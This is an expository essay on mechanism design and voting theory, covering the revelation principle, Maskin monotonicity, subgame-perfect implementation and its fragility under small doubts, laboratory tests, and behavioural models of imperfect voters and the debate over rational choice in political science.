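Voters don't need to predict one another under a strategy-proof rule, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that few such rules exist when there are three or more options. A designer who wants to use any other rule must forecast how people will play the game it creates, even if nobody has played it before. Economists usually assume that people choose their best action and correctly predict what others will do, because this assumption yields a forecast for almost any game.

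Implementation theory studies what a designer can achieve if people act rationally. The designer's goal, f, specifies the result f(θ) they want in each possible state of the world θ. In an election, θ might be the preference profile and f(θ) the option that would win under Borda's rule if everyone voted honestly. The designer doesn't know θ, so the result has to depend on what people reveal. A mechanism turns people's messages into a result, and it implements f if its equilibria lead to f(θ) in every state.

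A mechanism may have several equilibria, so Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) distinguishes full implementation, in which every equilibrium gives the desired result, from partial implementation, in which at least one does.

### The revelation principle

Messages can be anything from a tick to several rounds of bidding, so a designer could never try every mechanism. The revelation principle, which economists developed between 1973 and 1979, makes this unnecessary. If any mechanism partially implements f, so does the direct mechanism, which asks everyone for their private information and applies f to the answers.

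Let θᵢ be what person i privately knows, such as their own ranking. In an equilibrium of the original mechanism, i sends the message σᵢ(θᵢ), and a function g turns everyone's messages into the desired result. Now suppose that the designer asks for θᵢ directly and works out the messages on people's behalf. If everyone else is honest and i falsely reports θ′ᵢ, the result is

g(σᵢ(θ′ᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)).

But i could have obtained this in the original mechanism by sending σᵢ(θ′ᵢ) and chose σᵢ(θᵢ) instead, so honesty is at least as good for i as any lie.

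That last step works only if i chooses optimally and has correct beliefs. If i had sent σᵢ(θᵢ) by mistake, a false report might now get i a better outcome. If i had misjudged the others, σᵢ(θᵢ) would be the best reply to the messages i expected, but the direct mechanism uses the messages the others actually send. The step also assumes that i's choice doesn't depend on rejected options, because the direct mechanism drops every message that nobody would have sent in equilibrium.

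The same proof works for dominant strategies, in which case the direct mechanism is strategy-proof. This is why changing the form of the ballot doesn't avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

### When people know one another's preferences

The revelation principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Suppose the members of a committee know one another's preferences and the designer doesn't. The designer could ask each member to report everyone's preferences and then act on the majority report. With three or more members, honesty is an equilibrium, because no single member can change the majority report. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to report the same false preferences.

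In 1977 the economist Eric Maskin found that a goal can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it meets a condition known as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a is the desired result in one state, and in a second state nobody ranks a below any option that they ranked no higher than a in the first. Then a must also be the desired result in the second state.

This is necessary because an equilibrium that produces a in the first state is still an equilibrium in the second. In the first state, nobody can get a result they like better than a by changing only their own message, and this remains true in the second. The same messages therefore still produce a, so the mechanism fails if the designer wanted something else in the second state.

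Borda's rule violates the condition. In Meir's example, a wins when voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates b, a, c, d and voter 3 ranks them a, c, d, b. If voter 3's true ranking is a, b, c, d instead, the Borda winner is b, even though a has not fallen in anybody's ranking. So no mechanism can guarantee that every Nash equilibrium elects the true Borda winner, even if all the voters know one another's preferences.

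With three or more people, Maskin monotonicity is also sufficient for a goal to be implementable in Nash equilibrium, provided the goal never rejects an option that all but one person rank first. But complete information helps the designer little when the goal names a single winner. If people may have any preferences and at least three options can win, the only such goals that are both efficient and implementable in Nash equilibrium are dictatorships. Goals that allow several winners can be implemented, such as accepting any option unless everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

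### A game that depends on common knowledge

In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that games with several stages can achieve almost any goal under complete information. They used subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium in which everyone's plan must be best at every stage, including stages that play never reaches. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

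*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with a sale. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Buyer and seller both know the quality, but no court can verify it. The goal is for the buyer to pay exactly what the good is worth.

1. The buyer announces the quality. If the announcement is "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
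2. If the announcement is "low", the seller either accepts 10, which ends the game, or challenges.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer announces "low". After a challenge, the buyer would accept the offer, because a gain of 8 is better than a 50% chance of a good worth 14. The seller would then receive 15 instead of 10, so the seller challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, instead of the 0 that honesty would give. If the quality really is low, the buyer would refuse the offer, because a 50% chance of a good worth 10 is better than a gain of 4. A challenge would cost the seller the fine, so the seller accepts 10.

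This goal is not Maskin monotonic. A sale at 10 is the desired result when quality is low. When quality is high, the buyer likes that sale even more and the seller likes it as much as before, so a monotonic goal would keep the price at 10.

The game works if the quality is common knowledge. Suppose instead that each party sees only a signal of the quality, and that the seller's signal is wrong about once in a hundred times and the buyer's about once in ten thousand. Both signals are high, but the buyer announces "low". If buyers are normally honest, the seller concludes that the buyer's signal was low. If high and low quality were equally likely at the start, the odds are now about 100 to 1 that the quality is low, because the buyer's signal is much more reliable. The seller therefore expects the buyer to refuse the offer, and doesn't challenge. A buyer who foresees this will lie, so honesty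 is no longer an equilibrium, however small the doubts are.

With a different kind of signal, the game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. The buyer would take a challenge as a sign that the seller had seen evidence of low quality, and would refuse the offer. So the seller is right not to challenge, and the buyer pays 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14.

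Aghion and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a goal isn't Maskin monotonic, any game with finitely many moves that achieves it acquires a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts. The game must have a Nash equilibrium with the wrong result because, by Maskin's theorem, no game can implement such a goal in Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection excludes that equilibrium because it rests on a threat that isn't believable, but a small doubt can make the threat believable. Aghion and colleagues' result also covers a committee that uses such a game to elect the Borda winner.

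*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, objects that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. The bad equilibrium in the sale requires the opposite, because the buyer must trust the seller's evidence about what the good is worth to the buyer. But the objection doesn't restore honesty in the other example, where the buyer is the better informed of the two.

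### The sale in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a version of this game in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. The good was worth 70 or 20, the price was half the announced value, and the seller could challenge either announcement. A buyer with a high-quality good who responded sensibly to challenges would earn the following amounts.

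| Announcement | Seller accepts it | Seller challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| "High" (honest) | 35 | −25 |
| "Low" (false) | 60 | 20 |

Lying earns the buyer more in both columns, so honesty is more profitable only if the seller challenges lies and accepts honest announcements. With perfect information, sellers mostly did this, challenging 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of honest "high" announcements. Yet buyers with high-quality goods lied 30.8 per cent of the time.

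In further sessions, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. On average, buyers put the chance that a seller would challenge an honest "high" announcement at 30.4 per cent, but the true figure in those sessions was 9.1 per cent. If q is that chance, an honest buyer earns 35 − 60q on average, so when q exceeds a quarter, lying pays more, even if the seller is certain to challenge the lie. Most of the buyers who told the truth held beliefs that made lying look more profitable. The experimenters conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the mechanism.

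These buyers could plan ahead and responded sensibly to challenges, but they didn't trust the sellers to be rational. When the experimenters stopped sellers from challenging a "high" announcement, lying fell sharply.

They also gave both parties signals that were correct only 90 or 95 per cent of the time. Lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not decline with experience. Signals that were correct 99 per cent of the time produced as much lying as those correct 95 per cent. Lying remained common with imperfect signals even when the seller could no longer challenge a "high" announcement.

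Revenge is another obstacle. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that large fines provoke people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. In the sale, a buyer who has lied and paid the fine may refuse the offer just to hurt the seller. The experiment with goods worth 70 or 20 discouraged this by making revenge cost the buyer 60 cents for every dollar it cost the seller. Estimates from a related experiment suggest that people would pay only 17 to 46 cents. Fehr and colleagues also designed a mechanism that takes people's wish to reciprocate into account, and it achieved high rates of honesty.

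Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, replaced the sequence of announcement and challenge with a two-stage mechanism in which people report simultaneously. The mechanism relies on a weaker assumption than equilibrium: people start out believing one another to be rational, but need not predict one another's moves correctly. It performed well in the laboratory with and without perfect information, and better than several earlier mechanisms. This is consistent with the fragility theorem, under which some small doubts, but not necessarily all, produce a bad equilibrium.

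### People without consistent preferences

Maskin's condition refers to rankings, so it can't be applied to people who have none. De Clippel's *Behavioral Implementation* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) describes each person by what they would choose from every possible menu. Someone on a hiring committee might choose b from candidates a, b and c, but choose a once the list also includes a′, a weaker candidate who resembles a. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, and no ranking can produce both choices.

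De Clippel also redefines equilibrium. A person's menu is the set of results they can reach by changing only their own message. A set of messages is an equilibrium if its result is what each person would choose from their own menu.

Maskin monotonicity then has a natural replacement. For every state, the designer must be able to find a menu for each person from which that person would choose the desired result. If everyone would still choose it from the same menus in another state, it must be the desired result there too. For people with consistent rankings, this is the same as Maskin's condition.

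The revelation principle holds only in a weaker form. If a committee member supports option a because a′ is also available, a direct mechanism that leaves out a′ may change the member's choice. The designer may therefore have to add decoys, messages that nobody will send but that make honesty look like the best choice.

People's inconsistency does little to help a designer avoid dictatorship. Suppose the designer wants a single winner, at least three options can win, and the designer can't rule out any clear order of preference among them. De Clippel proves that if an efficient goal is implementable, whether in Nash equilibrium or in dominant strategies, there is one person whose favourite always wins, where a favourite is an option that the person would choose from any menu containing it. When that person has no favourite, other people can affect the outcome. For example, one committee member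 could make the decision unless they are prone to the attraction effect, in which case a colleague decides.

Designers can sometimes exploit a particular weakness. Suppose the members of a support group want to eat well but can each resist only one temptation at a time. A member offered salad or pizza takes the salad. If a burger is also on the menu, choosing the salad means resisting two temptations, so the member takes the pizza. If the group is large enough, a simple mechanism always achieves the best long-term result, because it in effect adds up the members' willpower.

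The approach also covers participants that are themselves groups. For example, the head of a university department might vote according to the majority preferences of its members. If these preferences form a cycle, the problem Arrow identified in group decisions arises within a single participant.

Barlo and Dalkıran (2020), in another paper called *Behavioral Implementation*, extend this work to people with private information. They allow for status-quo bias and cyclic preferences as well as the attraction effect, and a person's biases may differ from one state to another. In their equilibrium, no one would want to change their message even after learning everything the others know. As in the standard theory, they find conditions that a goal must meet to be achievable and others that guarantee it is. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, consider people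 who choose inconsistently and can act in groups, and find that this greatly affects what a designer can do.

### People with wrong expectations

Other researchers still assume that people choose optimally, but no longer that their beliefs are correct. When people have private information, the usual constraint on designers is Bayesian incentive compatibility, which means that nobody expects to gain by a false report if the others are honest. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano proved in 2019 that full implementation of a social choice function still requires this condition when people reason at level k and so underestimate how far others think ahead.

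Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, explains why incentive compatibility is so hard to avoid. Suppose the designer wants the mechanism to produce f whatever mixture of levels turns up. A level-2 person expects to meet level-1 people, and since the mechanism produces f for that mixture too, they expect f if they play their own part. If they act like a level-2 person with different private information, they expect the result that f gives for that information. They will play their own part only if they prefer the first result, which is what incentive compatibility requires. Wrong beliefs about the others make no difference, because the mechanism produces f for every mixture.

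This also makes level-k reasoning unlikely to offer a way around Majumdar and Sen's impossibility result for voting. For almost all independent beliefs, a designer who wants a single winner that depends only on rankings would still be left with dictatorships. Rubbini shows that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 result about trade also carries over to level-k reasoning. They proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, in general no mechanism without an outside subsidy can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

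The constraint is weaker in two cases. The first is when the designer accepts several different goals. People may then expect the mechanism to achieve different ones, and the designer can give each person a reason for honesty that depends on their own expectation, so no single goal has to satisfy everybody. The second is cursed equilibrium, in which people neglect what others' actions reveal. They may not notice that they would benefit from imitating someone with different information, and as long as they don't, the designer can achieve goals that people who reason better would undermine.

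### People who distort probabilities

Even people with correct beliefs may not judge a risk by averaging over its possible results. According to cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, people judge results as gains or losses and give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Phade and Anantharam show that the revelation principle fails for such people in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021).

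In one example, a person weighing up a prize treats a 50 per cent chance of winning it as if it were only about 43 per cent. With that weighting, four prospects are worth almost the same to that person.

| Prospect | Value to this person |
|---|---|
| Equal chances of 4.60 and 0 | 2 |
| Equal chances of 3.30 and 1 | 2 |
| 1.99 for certain | 1.99 |
| A coin toss between the first two prospects | 1.985 |

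The person prefers each of the two gambles to the certain 1.99, but prefers the certain 1.99 to a coin toss between the gambles. An expected-utility maximiser would not have these preferences, because a mixture of two prospects worth 2 is also worth 2. Suppose an honest report gives the person one gamble or the other, depending on what someone else reports, and a lie gives them 1.99. Honesty is the best reply to either report, so it is a dominant strategy in the usual sense. But if the person thinks the other's two possible reports are equally likely, they will lie.

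This example works only if the voting rule's results are themselves gambles. When a rule elects a definite winner and an honest ballot is best against every combination of the other ballots, honesty gives a voter at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any given level of satisfaction. Voters who follow this version of prospect theory then never prefer a dishonest ballot, so strategy-proof rules that don't use chance remain strategy-proof for them.

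The revelation principle fails because the direct mechanism can merge gambles that people originally judged separately. Someone choosing at random between two messages faced a separate gamble with each. The direct mechanism makes that random choice for them, so they now face the mixture of the two gambles. Phade and Anantharam restore a version of the principle by adding a mediator, who first sends each person a private random message. The final result depends on these messages as well as on people's reports. Each message can stand for one of the choices the person might have made, so the person again judges one gamble at a time, and honesty is an equilibrium whatever the message.

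### People who might do anything

A designer can try to make participants' mistakes harmless instead of modelling them. According to de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz studied in 2002 which goals a designer can implement when some participants are "faulty" and may behave in any way. The designer knows only an upper limit on how many there are. Everyone else's action must be best for them whatever the faulty participants do. If the limit is zero, this is Nash equilibrium, and if everyone but oneself might be faulty, it requires a dominant strategy. As the designer allows for more faulty participants, the problem gets closer to the one that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers.

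In *Safe Implementation* (2023), the designer specifies both the desired results and a wider set of acceptable ones, and the mechanism need only produce an acceptable result when people make mistakes. The conditions for this generalise Maskin's and are easy to meet in some important economic problems. How useful this approach is for elections would depend on whether voters could agree on which wrong winners were acceptable.

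### Mechanisms that confuse people

Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, ask whether a designer always benefits from simplifying a mechanism that people find hard. They call a mechanism simple if everyone can work out their best strategy with their limited reasoning, and complex otherwise. They assume that people avoid any strategy they can see is worse than another, but they don't predict how a confused person chooses among the rest.

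In one example, two people choose among a, b and c, and every pair of rankings is equally likely. Each person gets 1 if their first choice wins, ½ for their second and 0 for their third. The designer is averse to risk and cares about whoever does worse. If people can recognise only obviously dominant strategies, the best simple mechanism is a dictatorship.

The alternative is to let the first person pick one of three menus, {a}, {b} or {a, c}, from which the second person chooses the winner. The right menu is plainly {a} if the first person likes a best, {b} if they like b best, and {a, c} if they rank the options c, a, b. Only the ranking c, b, a leaves the right menu unclear, because {b} guarantees their second-ranked option while {a, c} could give them either their first or their last.

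Suppose the designer scores a result 1 if the worse-off person gets their first choice, 0.75 if they get their second and 0 if they get their last. Dictatorship scores 0.583 on average. The menus score 0.604 if the confused person picks {a, c} and 0.611 if they pick {b}. The designer can't predict what that person will do but does better than under dictatorship either way, and the second person now has some influence.

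A designer can do better by not insisting that the mechanism be simple for everyone. Li and Dworczak prove that whenever making a mechanism simple for one more kind of person would change the results for the others, then for some objective, a complex mechanism does better than any simple one. In the library example, if a few residents might not prefer nearer sites, choosing the median favourite is no longer strategy-proof and only dictatorships are simple. If such residents are rare enough, a designer who prefers the median to a dictatorship can still use it and accept that those residents may not know how to vote.

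When a seller has one object to sell, an ascending auction is the best simple mechanism, and no complex mechanism is sure to earn more. The seller might still let bidders jump ahead of the current price, because this loses nothing if nobody jumps and earns more if somebody does. Bidders who can't reason case by case might see a reason to jump, although it never helps them.

The two examples give different reasons to doubt that simplicity should be a goal in itself. In the vote, confusion is a side effect of giving a second person a say, while in the auction the seller profits from the bidder's mistake. Li and Dworczak evaluate mechanisms by the designer's objective, which needn't include the participants' welfare. They acknowledge that a complex mechanism may discourage people from taking part, and their framework can require that everyone sees a reason to participate. The menu rule in the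 vote also has a problem with trust. Shengwu Li's result on obvious strategy-proofness implies that an organiser who deals with each voter in private can't credibly promise to follow the rule, whereas under the dictatorship the dictator would know at once if the organiser had cheated.

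## Why no model of imperfect voters has replaced the rational one

Few economists or political scientists believe that voters meet all six assumptions of the theory. Those who still use the rational voter model argue instead that only a model's predictions matter, that individual errors cancel out in large groups, that voters learn, or that institutions determine the result whatever voters think.

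### Judging a model by its predictions

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, so long as its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots can be predicted by assuming that the player solves equations for the paths of the balls, though nobody thinks the player does. On this view, the fact that hardly anyone works out the probability of a tie doesn't count against the calculus of voting.

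Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, distinguish psychological realism, which means that people think as the model describes, from behavioural realism, which means that they act as it describes. The equations for an expert billiard player's shots have only behavioural realism, which is enough to predict the shots. But anyone who defends the rational model this way must explain why people who don't do the reasoning would still act correctly. In billiards, the reason is that players who kept missing would not be experts. Friedman gave a similar reason for firms, which must make profits to survive, but he gave none for individuals, and voters don't lose the right to vote by voting badly.

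Friedman also held that a theory must come with a statement of where it works. The formula for falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a ball dropped from a roof but a very wrong one for a feather. Similarly, the rational voter model predicted how turnout would vary in Levine and Palfrey's experiments, but not how many people vote in national elections or how they respond to polls. By Friedman's test, the model is useful for some comparisons but poor at predicting individual ballots.

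Models have uses other than prediction. Davis (2022), writing about international relations, argues that theories built on as-if assumptions can help decision-makers achieve their goals. A designer of voting rules might likewise look for a rule's weak points by asking what fully rational voters would do, without expecting real voters to exploit them.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

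Suppose 1,001 people choose between two options by majority. A hundred of them know which option is better, and the other 901 vote at random, independently of one another. The better option needs only 401 of the 901 random votes to win. It gets about 450 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, so it wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

This result, which Caplan and others call the miracle of aggregation, would explain why electorates seem wiser than their members. Miller (1996) remarks that it is hard to name a recent national election in which better use of the available information would have changed the vote substantially. He quotes the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought the electorate as a whole "behaves about as rationally and responsibly as we should expect".

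The calculation changes if the 901 uninformed voters share a bias, even a small one.

| Chance that an uninformed voter picks the better option | Expected votes for it, out of 1,001 | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 550 | over 99.9% |
| 45% | about 505 | 63% |
| 44% | about 496 | 39% |
| 40% | about 460 | 0.3% |

The informed tenth can offset a bias of up to about five and a half percentage points among uninformed voters. Caplan (2008) accepts in *Majorities Against Utility* that a slight bias may do no harm when there are only two options. A larger electorate does not reduce the damage from a larger bias. With a million voters, a tenth of them informed, the better option would almost certainly win if uninformed voters picked it 45 per cent of the time, but almost certainly lose if they picked it 44 per cent of the time.

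Errors can also coincide without always favouring the same side. Suppose the news that reaches the public is sound in 70 per cent of elections, and each voter is then right with probability 0.6. In the rest it is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.4. Each voter is therefore right 54 per cent of the time overall. If 1,001 such voters erred independently, the majority would be right 99.4 per cent of the time. Because they err together, it is right only about 70 per cent of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not prevent this, because voters still share evidence, concepts and circumstances.

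Whether real voters' errors cancel out is a question of fact. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan rejects the comforting view that some people underestimate the benefits of immigration, others overestimate them, and politicians win by following the truth in between. One of his reasons is that the public's answers on economic questions differ from economists' even after allowing for income, job security, party and ideology. This comparison treats economists as the standard, though Caplan grants that they are fallible and claims only that their views are sensible relative to public opinion.

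Evidence about voting itself does not depend on such a standard. Leader bias moves everyone who has it towards the same candidate, so it cannot cancel. Being listed first on a ballot also favours one candidate in any one place, but California rotates the order of the names, which spreads the advantage across the candidates in statewide races and can make the errors cancel.

Even independent errors cancel out only under some voting rules. If twelve jurors all mean to convict and each has a 5 per cent chance of voting to acquit by mistake, a jury that must be unanimous convicts only 54 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, it would convict almost every time.

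Lehtinen and Kuorikoski conclude that anyone who relies on voters' errors cancelling out should check whether systematic errors change the model's result. They place the burden of proof on those who use assumptions known to be false.

### What elections can teach

Practice helped Granić's voters to coordinate, but bidders in sealed auctions and Duffy and Tavits's students kept making mistakes even after many rounds.

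Voters learn even less from public elections. If a ballot has one chance in 100,000 of changing the result, a person who votes every year for sixty years has about a 0.06 per cent chance of ever casting a decisive ballot. Voters can see that a divided majority lost, and may decide to cooperate next time, but they almost never see a result that their own ballot changed.

Voters also have little reason to learn. In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that, in some economic models, mistakes that cost each person almost nothing can greatly change the overall result. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski say rational choice theorists took this criticism seriously because it identified the assumption that mattered. Similarly, supporting the wrong candidate may cost a voter five cents in expected value, but 10,000 voters who do so can decide a close election.

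Parties and candidates may do the learning for voters. They have much more at stake than a single voter and can tell their supporters how to vote, as Bruce Poliquin did in Maine. This can make an electorate look sophisticated even though few voters could explain the strategy, but the instructions help only if they are sound.

### Constraints outside the voter's head

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn offered a different defence, arguing that rational choice theory works best where scarcity and competition leave people few options (summarised in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). Economists can predict that firms will seek profits without knowing what managers think, because the market selects for firms that behave as if they were maximising profit. Parties compete for office in a similar way, which makes them more predictable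 than individual voters.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs submit random bids and offers in a simulated market. The goods still went to nearly the right buyers, because a budget constraint kept the programs from trading at a loss. But nothing in a polling booth prevents people from voting against their own interests, so if everyone in a two-candidate election voted at random, the result would be unrelated to what they wanted.

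Some results about elections nevertheless depend little on voters' reasoning. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski give the example of Duverger's law, which has a mechanical cause and a psychological one. The mechanical cause is that a party with 15 per cent of the vote in every district normally wins no seats under plurality, so the largest parties get more than their share even if nobody votes strategically. The psychological cause is that voters who expect the small party to lose may desert it, and the assumption of rational voters matters only for this part.

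Anthony Downs's explanation of why two parties move towards the centre also requires little of voters. If opinion runs from left to right and people vote for the nearer party, each party can gain by moving towards its rival. Neither party needs to know whether voters choose by calculation or habit. The incentive weakens if voters on the wings become alienated and stay at home.

Satz and Ferejohn's argument defends the assumption of rational parties better than that of rational voters. Voters can vote however they like and almost never suffer for a bad choice, so they don't face the pressure that makes firms and parties predictable.

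### The quarrel over rational choice in political science

Green and Shapiro (1994), in *Pathologies of rational choice theory*, examined the areas where the theory was supposed to be most successful, including collective action, party behaviour and voting cycles, and found its achievements inadequate. They accused theorists of changing their models after seeing the evidence, testing them badly and withdrawing from topics where the models failed. The calculus of voting supports the first accusation, since theorists added the D term to resolve the paradox of turnout.

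Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, conceded that the theory had developed faster than researchers had tested it, but defended the practice of revising models. Rationality in the minimal sense means pursuing one's goals consistently and efficiently. It predicts nothing until the theorist adds assumptions about people's goals, information and constraints. When a prediction fails, the theorist can reasonably suspect those assumptions first. Johnson also argued that researchers can judge a tradition only against a rival, and that Green and Shapiro had not provided one.

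One case shows the strength and weakness of this reply. Green and another collaborator had studied white Americans' opposition to sending children to distant schools to end segregation. Self-interest had little to do with the opinions people gave in surveys, but much to do with who joined protests. Johnson called it unsurprising that rational people protest when a policy directly affects them. To explain the opinions, he sketched a rational account in which answering a survey takes little effort, while voicing opposition may improve a person's standing among friends. This account is plausible and resembles expressive voting, but Johnson produced it after seeing the result, which is what Green and Shapiro objected to. It can be tested only if it predicts something new, such as how opinions would change if nobody could talk about their answers.

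In *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory*, Cox (1999) argued that the critics had illustrated methodological faults in the approach but had not shown that it made no empirical contribution. Ferejohn and Satz, responding to the same critics, defended the search for general theories but allowed that one mechanism might govern only certain kinds of choice. Their position is compatible with using a rational model for parties and a different model for voters.

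Lehtinen and Kuorikoski reject the slogan that "you cannot beat something with nothing" if it means that every critic must supply a complete alternative, but they do ask critics to say what would happen if the doubtful assumption changed. Researchers have often done this for voting. Cursed jurors change which voting thresholds work in a large electorate, and leader bias can reverse the winner of a repeated poll. Johnson's demand for a rival is therefore easier to meet for voting now than in 1996, though the available rivals conflict with one another.

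### Many ways to be irrational

For a voter with known preferences and beliefs, a plurality election among three candidates normally has one best ballot. A theory of mistakes has to predict which of the other two ballots the voter casts, how often, and when. The voter might misjudge the poll, underestimate other voters, miscalculate, or enjoy supporting a loser, and each possibility leads to a different model. The models of imperfect jurors predicted different results for the same jury of three, and any two could both be partly right.

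Only deviations from correct choice need further explanation, and each needs its own. This asymmetry led John Harsanyi to argue that even an explanation of irrational behaviour needs a standard of rational behaviour.

However, the rational model gives less definite predictions for an electorate than for one voter. In the divided majority, the same preferences support three equilibria, each with different expectations. Johnson accepts that rational models can also give conflicting predictions when theorists assume different goals or attitudes to risk. "One way to be rational" therefore refers to a voter's best response to given beliefs and does not imply a single forecast of an election.

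Having too many alternative models is mainly a practical problem. Experiments that hold a model's settings fixed across many situations can rule some of them out, and tests on votes outside the fitted data have begun to do so. Such experiments are needed because some models, such as quantal response, can fit any choices if their assumptions about errors are flexible enough.

A further difficulty is that even if a behavioural model fitted perfectly, voters who believed its forecast might have a reason to depart from it. In Elkind and colleagues' four-person election, level-1 reasoning leads voters 1 and 2 to elect the option they like least. If voter 1 read that forecast and believed it, voter 1 would do better to vote honestly and elect b, and the forecast would be wrong. Only an equilibrium forecast gives nobody a reason to depart from it once everyone believes it. This matters much more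 to a designer who must explain a rule publicly than to a researcher whose forecast the voters never see.

### Behaviour that changes with the rule

A model that predicts ballots well under one voting rule may fail under another. Fairstein and colleagues tested their rules of thumb only under plurality. To use attainability-utility for ranked ballots, a theorist must decide how to turn its scores into a ranking.

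The obvious method is to rank the candidates by their scores. In the five-candidate poll, with equal weight on value and chances, the predicted ballot would be b, a, d, c, e. Under plurality, voting for b instead of a makes sense because a is almost last. Under instant runoff, ranking b above a gains the voter nothing in this poll, because c drops out first and a drops out next, even if a receives all of c's votes, and an honest ballot then passes to b.

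A voter who understands transfers would put candidate a first, while one who follows the plurality habit without thinking would put candidate b first. Fitting the rule of thumb to plurality ballots can't show which kind of voter is more common. Field studies don't settle this either, because they disagree about whether voters desert their favourites less under a runoff than under plurality.

Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a pattern in past behaviour may disappear when government policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. The rational model avoids this problem when the voting rule changes by keeping preferences fixed and working out new behaviour for each rule. Designers of voting rules can therefore use it to forecast behaviour under a rule that nobody has used, which is a large part of its appeal to them, though the forecast may be wrong.

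The remedy is to model how people form their rules of thumb instead of treating them as permanent. Experimenters could test such a model by having the same people vote under several voting rules with the same preferences, fitting the model to their behaviour under some of the rules, and checking whether it predicts their behaviour under the rest.

### Losing the standard for a good result

Comparing voting rules also requires a standard for a good winner. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe the usual method: the theorist fixes a preference profile, works out how people would behave under each rule, and judges every result against that profile. The profile need not be realistic, and theorists may choose random rankings because these give voting rules the most trouble. But the profile must be the same for every rule, or the results are not comparable.

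If voters are rational and understand the rule, their behaviour gives evidence about their preferences. If they make mistakes, someone may vote for b because they like b best, expect a to lose, or misunderstood the ballot. Field estimates of strategic voting already need a proxy for preferences, which nobody observes. Voters whose choices change with the order of the names may have no underlying ranking to estimate. More election data would not settle what counts as good for such voters.

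In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard for judging what is better for a person from their choices, without assuming those choices are consistent. By this standard, x is better than y for a person only if they never choose y when x is also available, whatever the other options are and however the options are presented. Suppose a voter would make the following choices if they could pick the winner alone.

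| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

Suppose a voter chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. The choices from pairs form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Under Bernheim and Rangel's test, one option is better than another if the voter never chooses the second when the first is available. By this test, a is better than b, and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked because the voter chooses c from the pair and a from all three. The test can never produce a cycle, because the voter could then choose nothing from the full list. But it can leave pairs unranked, so it doesn't supply the complete rankings that Arrow's theorem assumes.

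Those gaps matter when voters are closely divided. Suppose that of 100 voters, 45 always choose a over b, 42 always choose b over a, and 13 choose whichever is listed first. Then a wins 58 to 42 if it is listed first and loses 45 to 55 if it is listed second. Bernheim and Rangel's standard leaves the 13 without a preference between the two. A designer could ignore them and consider a the better winner by 45 to 42, but that is a further judgement about how to treat people whose choices conflict.

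Their standard also requires evidence of how a voter chooses between results. An expressive voter's ballot doesn't provide this, so it would have to come from another source, such as a hypothetical choice in a survey.

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, and Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, doubted that choices alone can reveal preferences, and argued that an economist should first state how people choose and then infer what they prefer. Suppose a minor candidate's name is always on the back of the ballot paper, and a voter who never turns it over always votes for a. Judging by choices alone, a seems better for this voter than the minor candidate, but on a theory of attention, the voter never compared the two. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices when there is evidence that people misunderstood their options. That helps here, but researchers then need a theory of mistakes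 again. If two theories fit the same votes but imply different preferences, the rightful winner may depend on which theory is used.

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that much behavioural welfare economics assumes, without psychological evidence, that there is a rational person inside each of us whose true preferences are hidden by errors. Sugden has instead proposed judging institutions by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. This works naturally for markets, where two people can each buy what they want. It is harder to apply to an election, because there is only one winner and giving one voter more power to choose that winner leaves the others with less.
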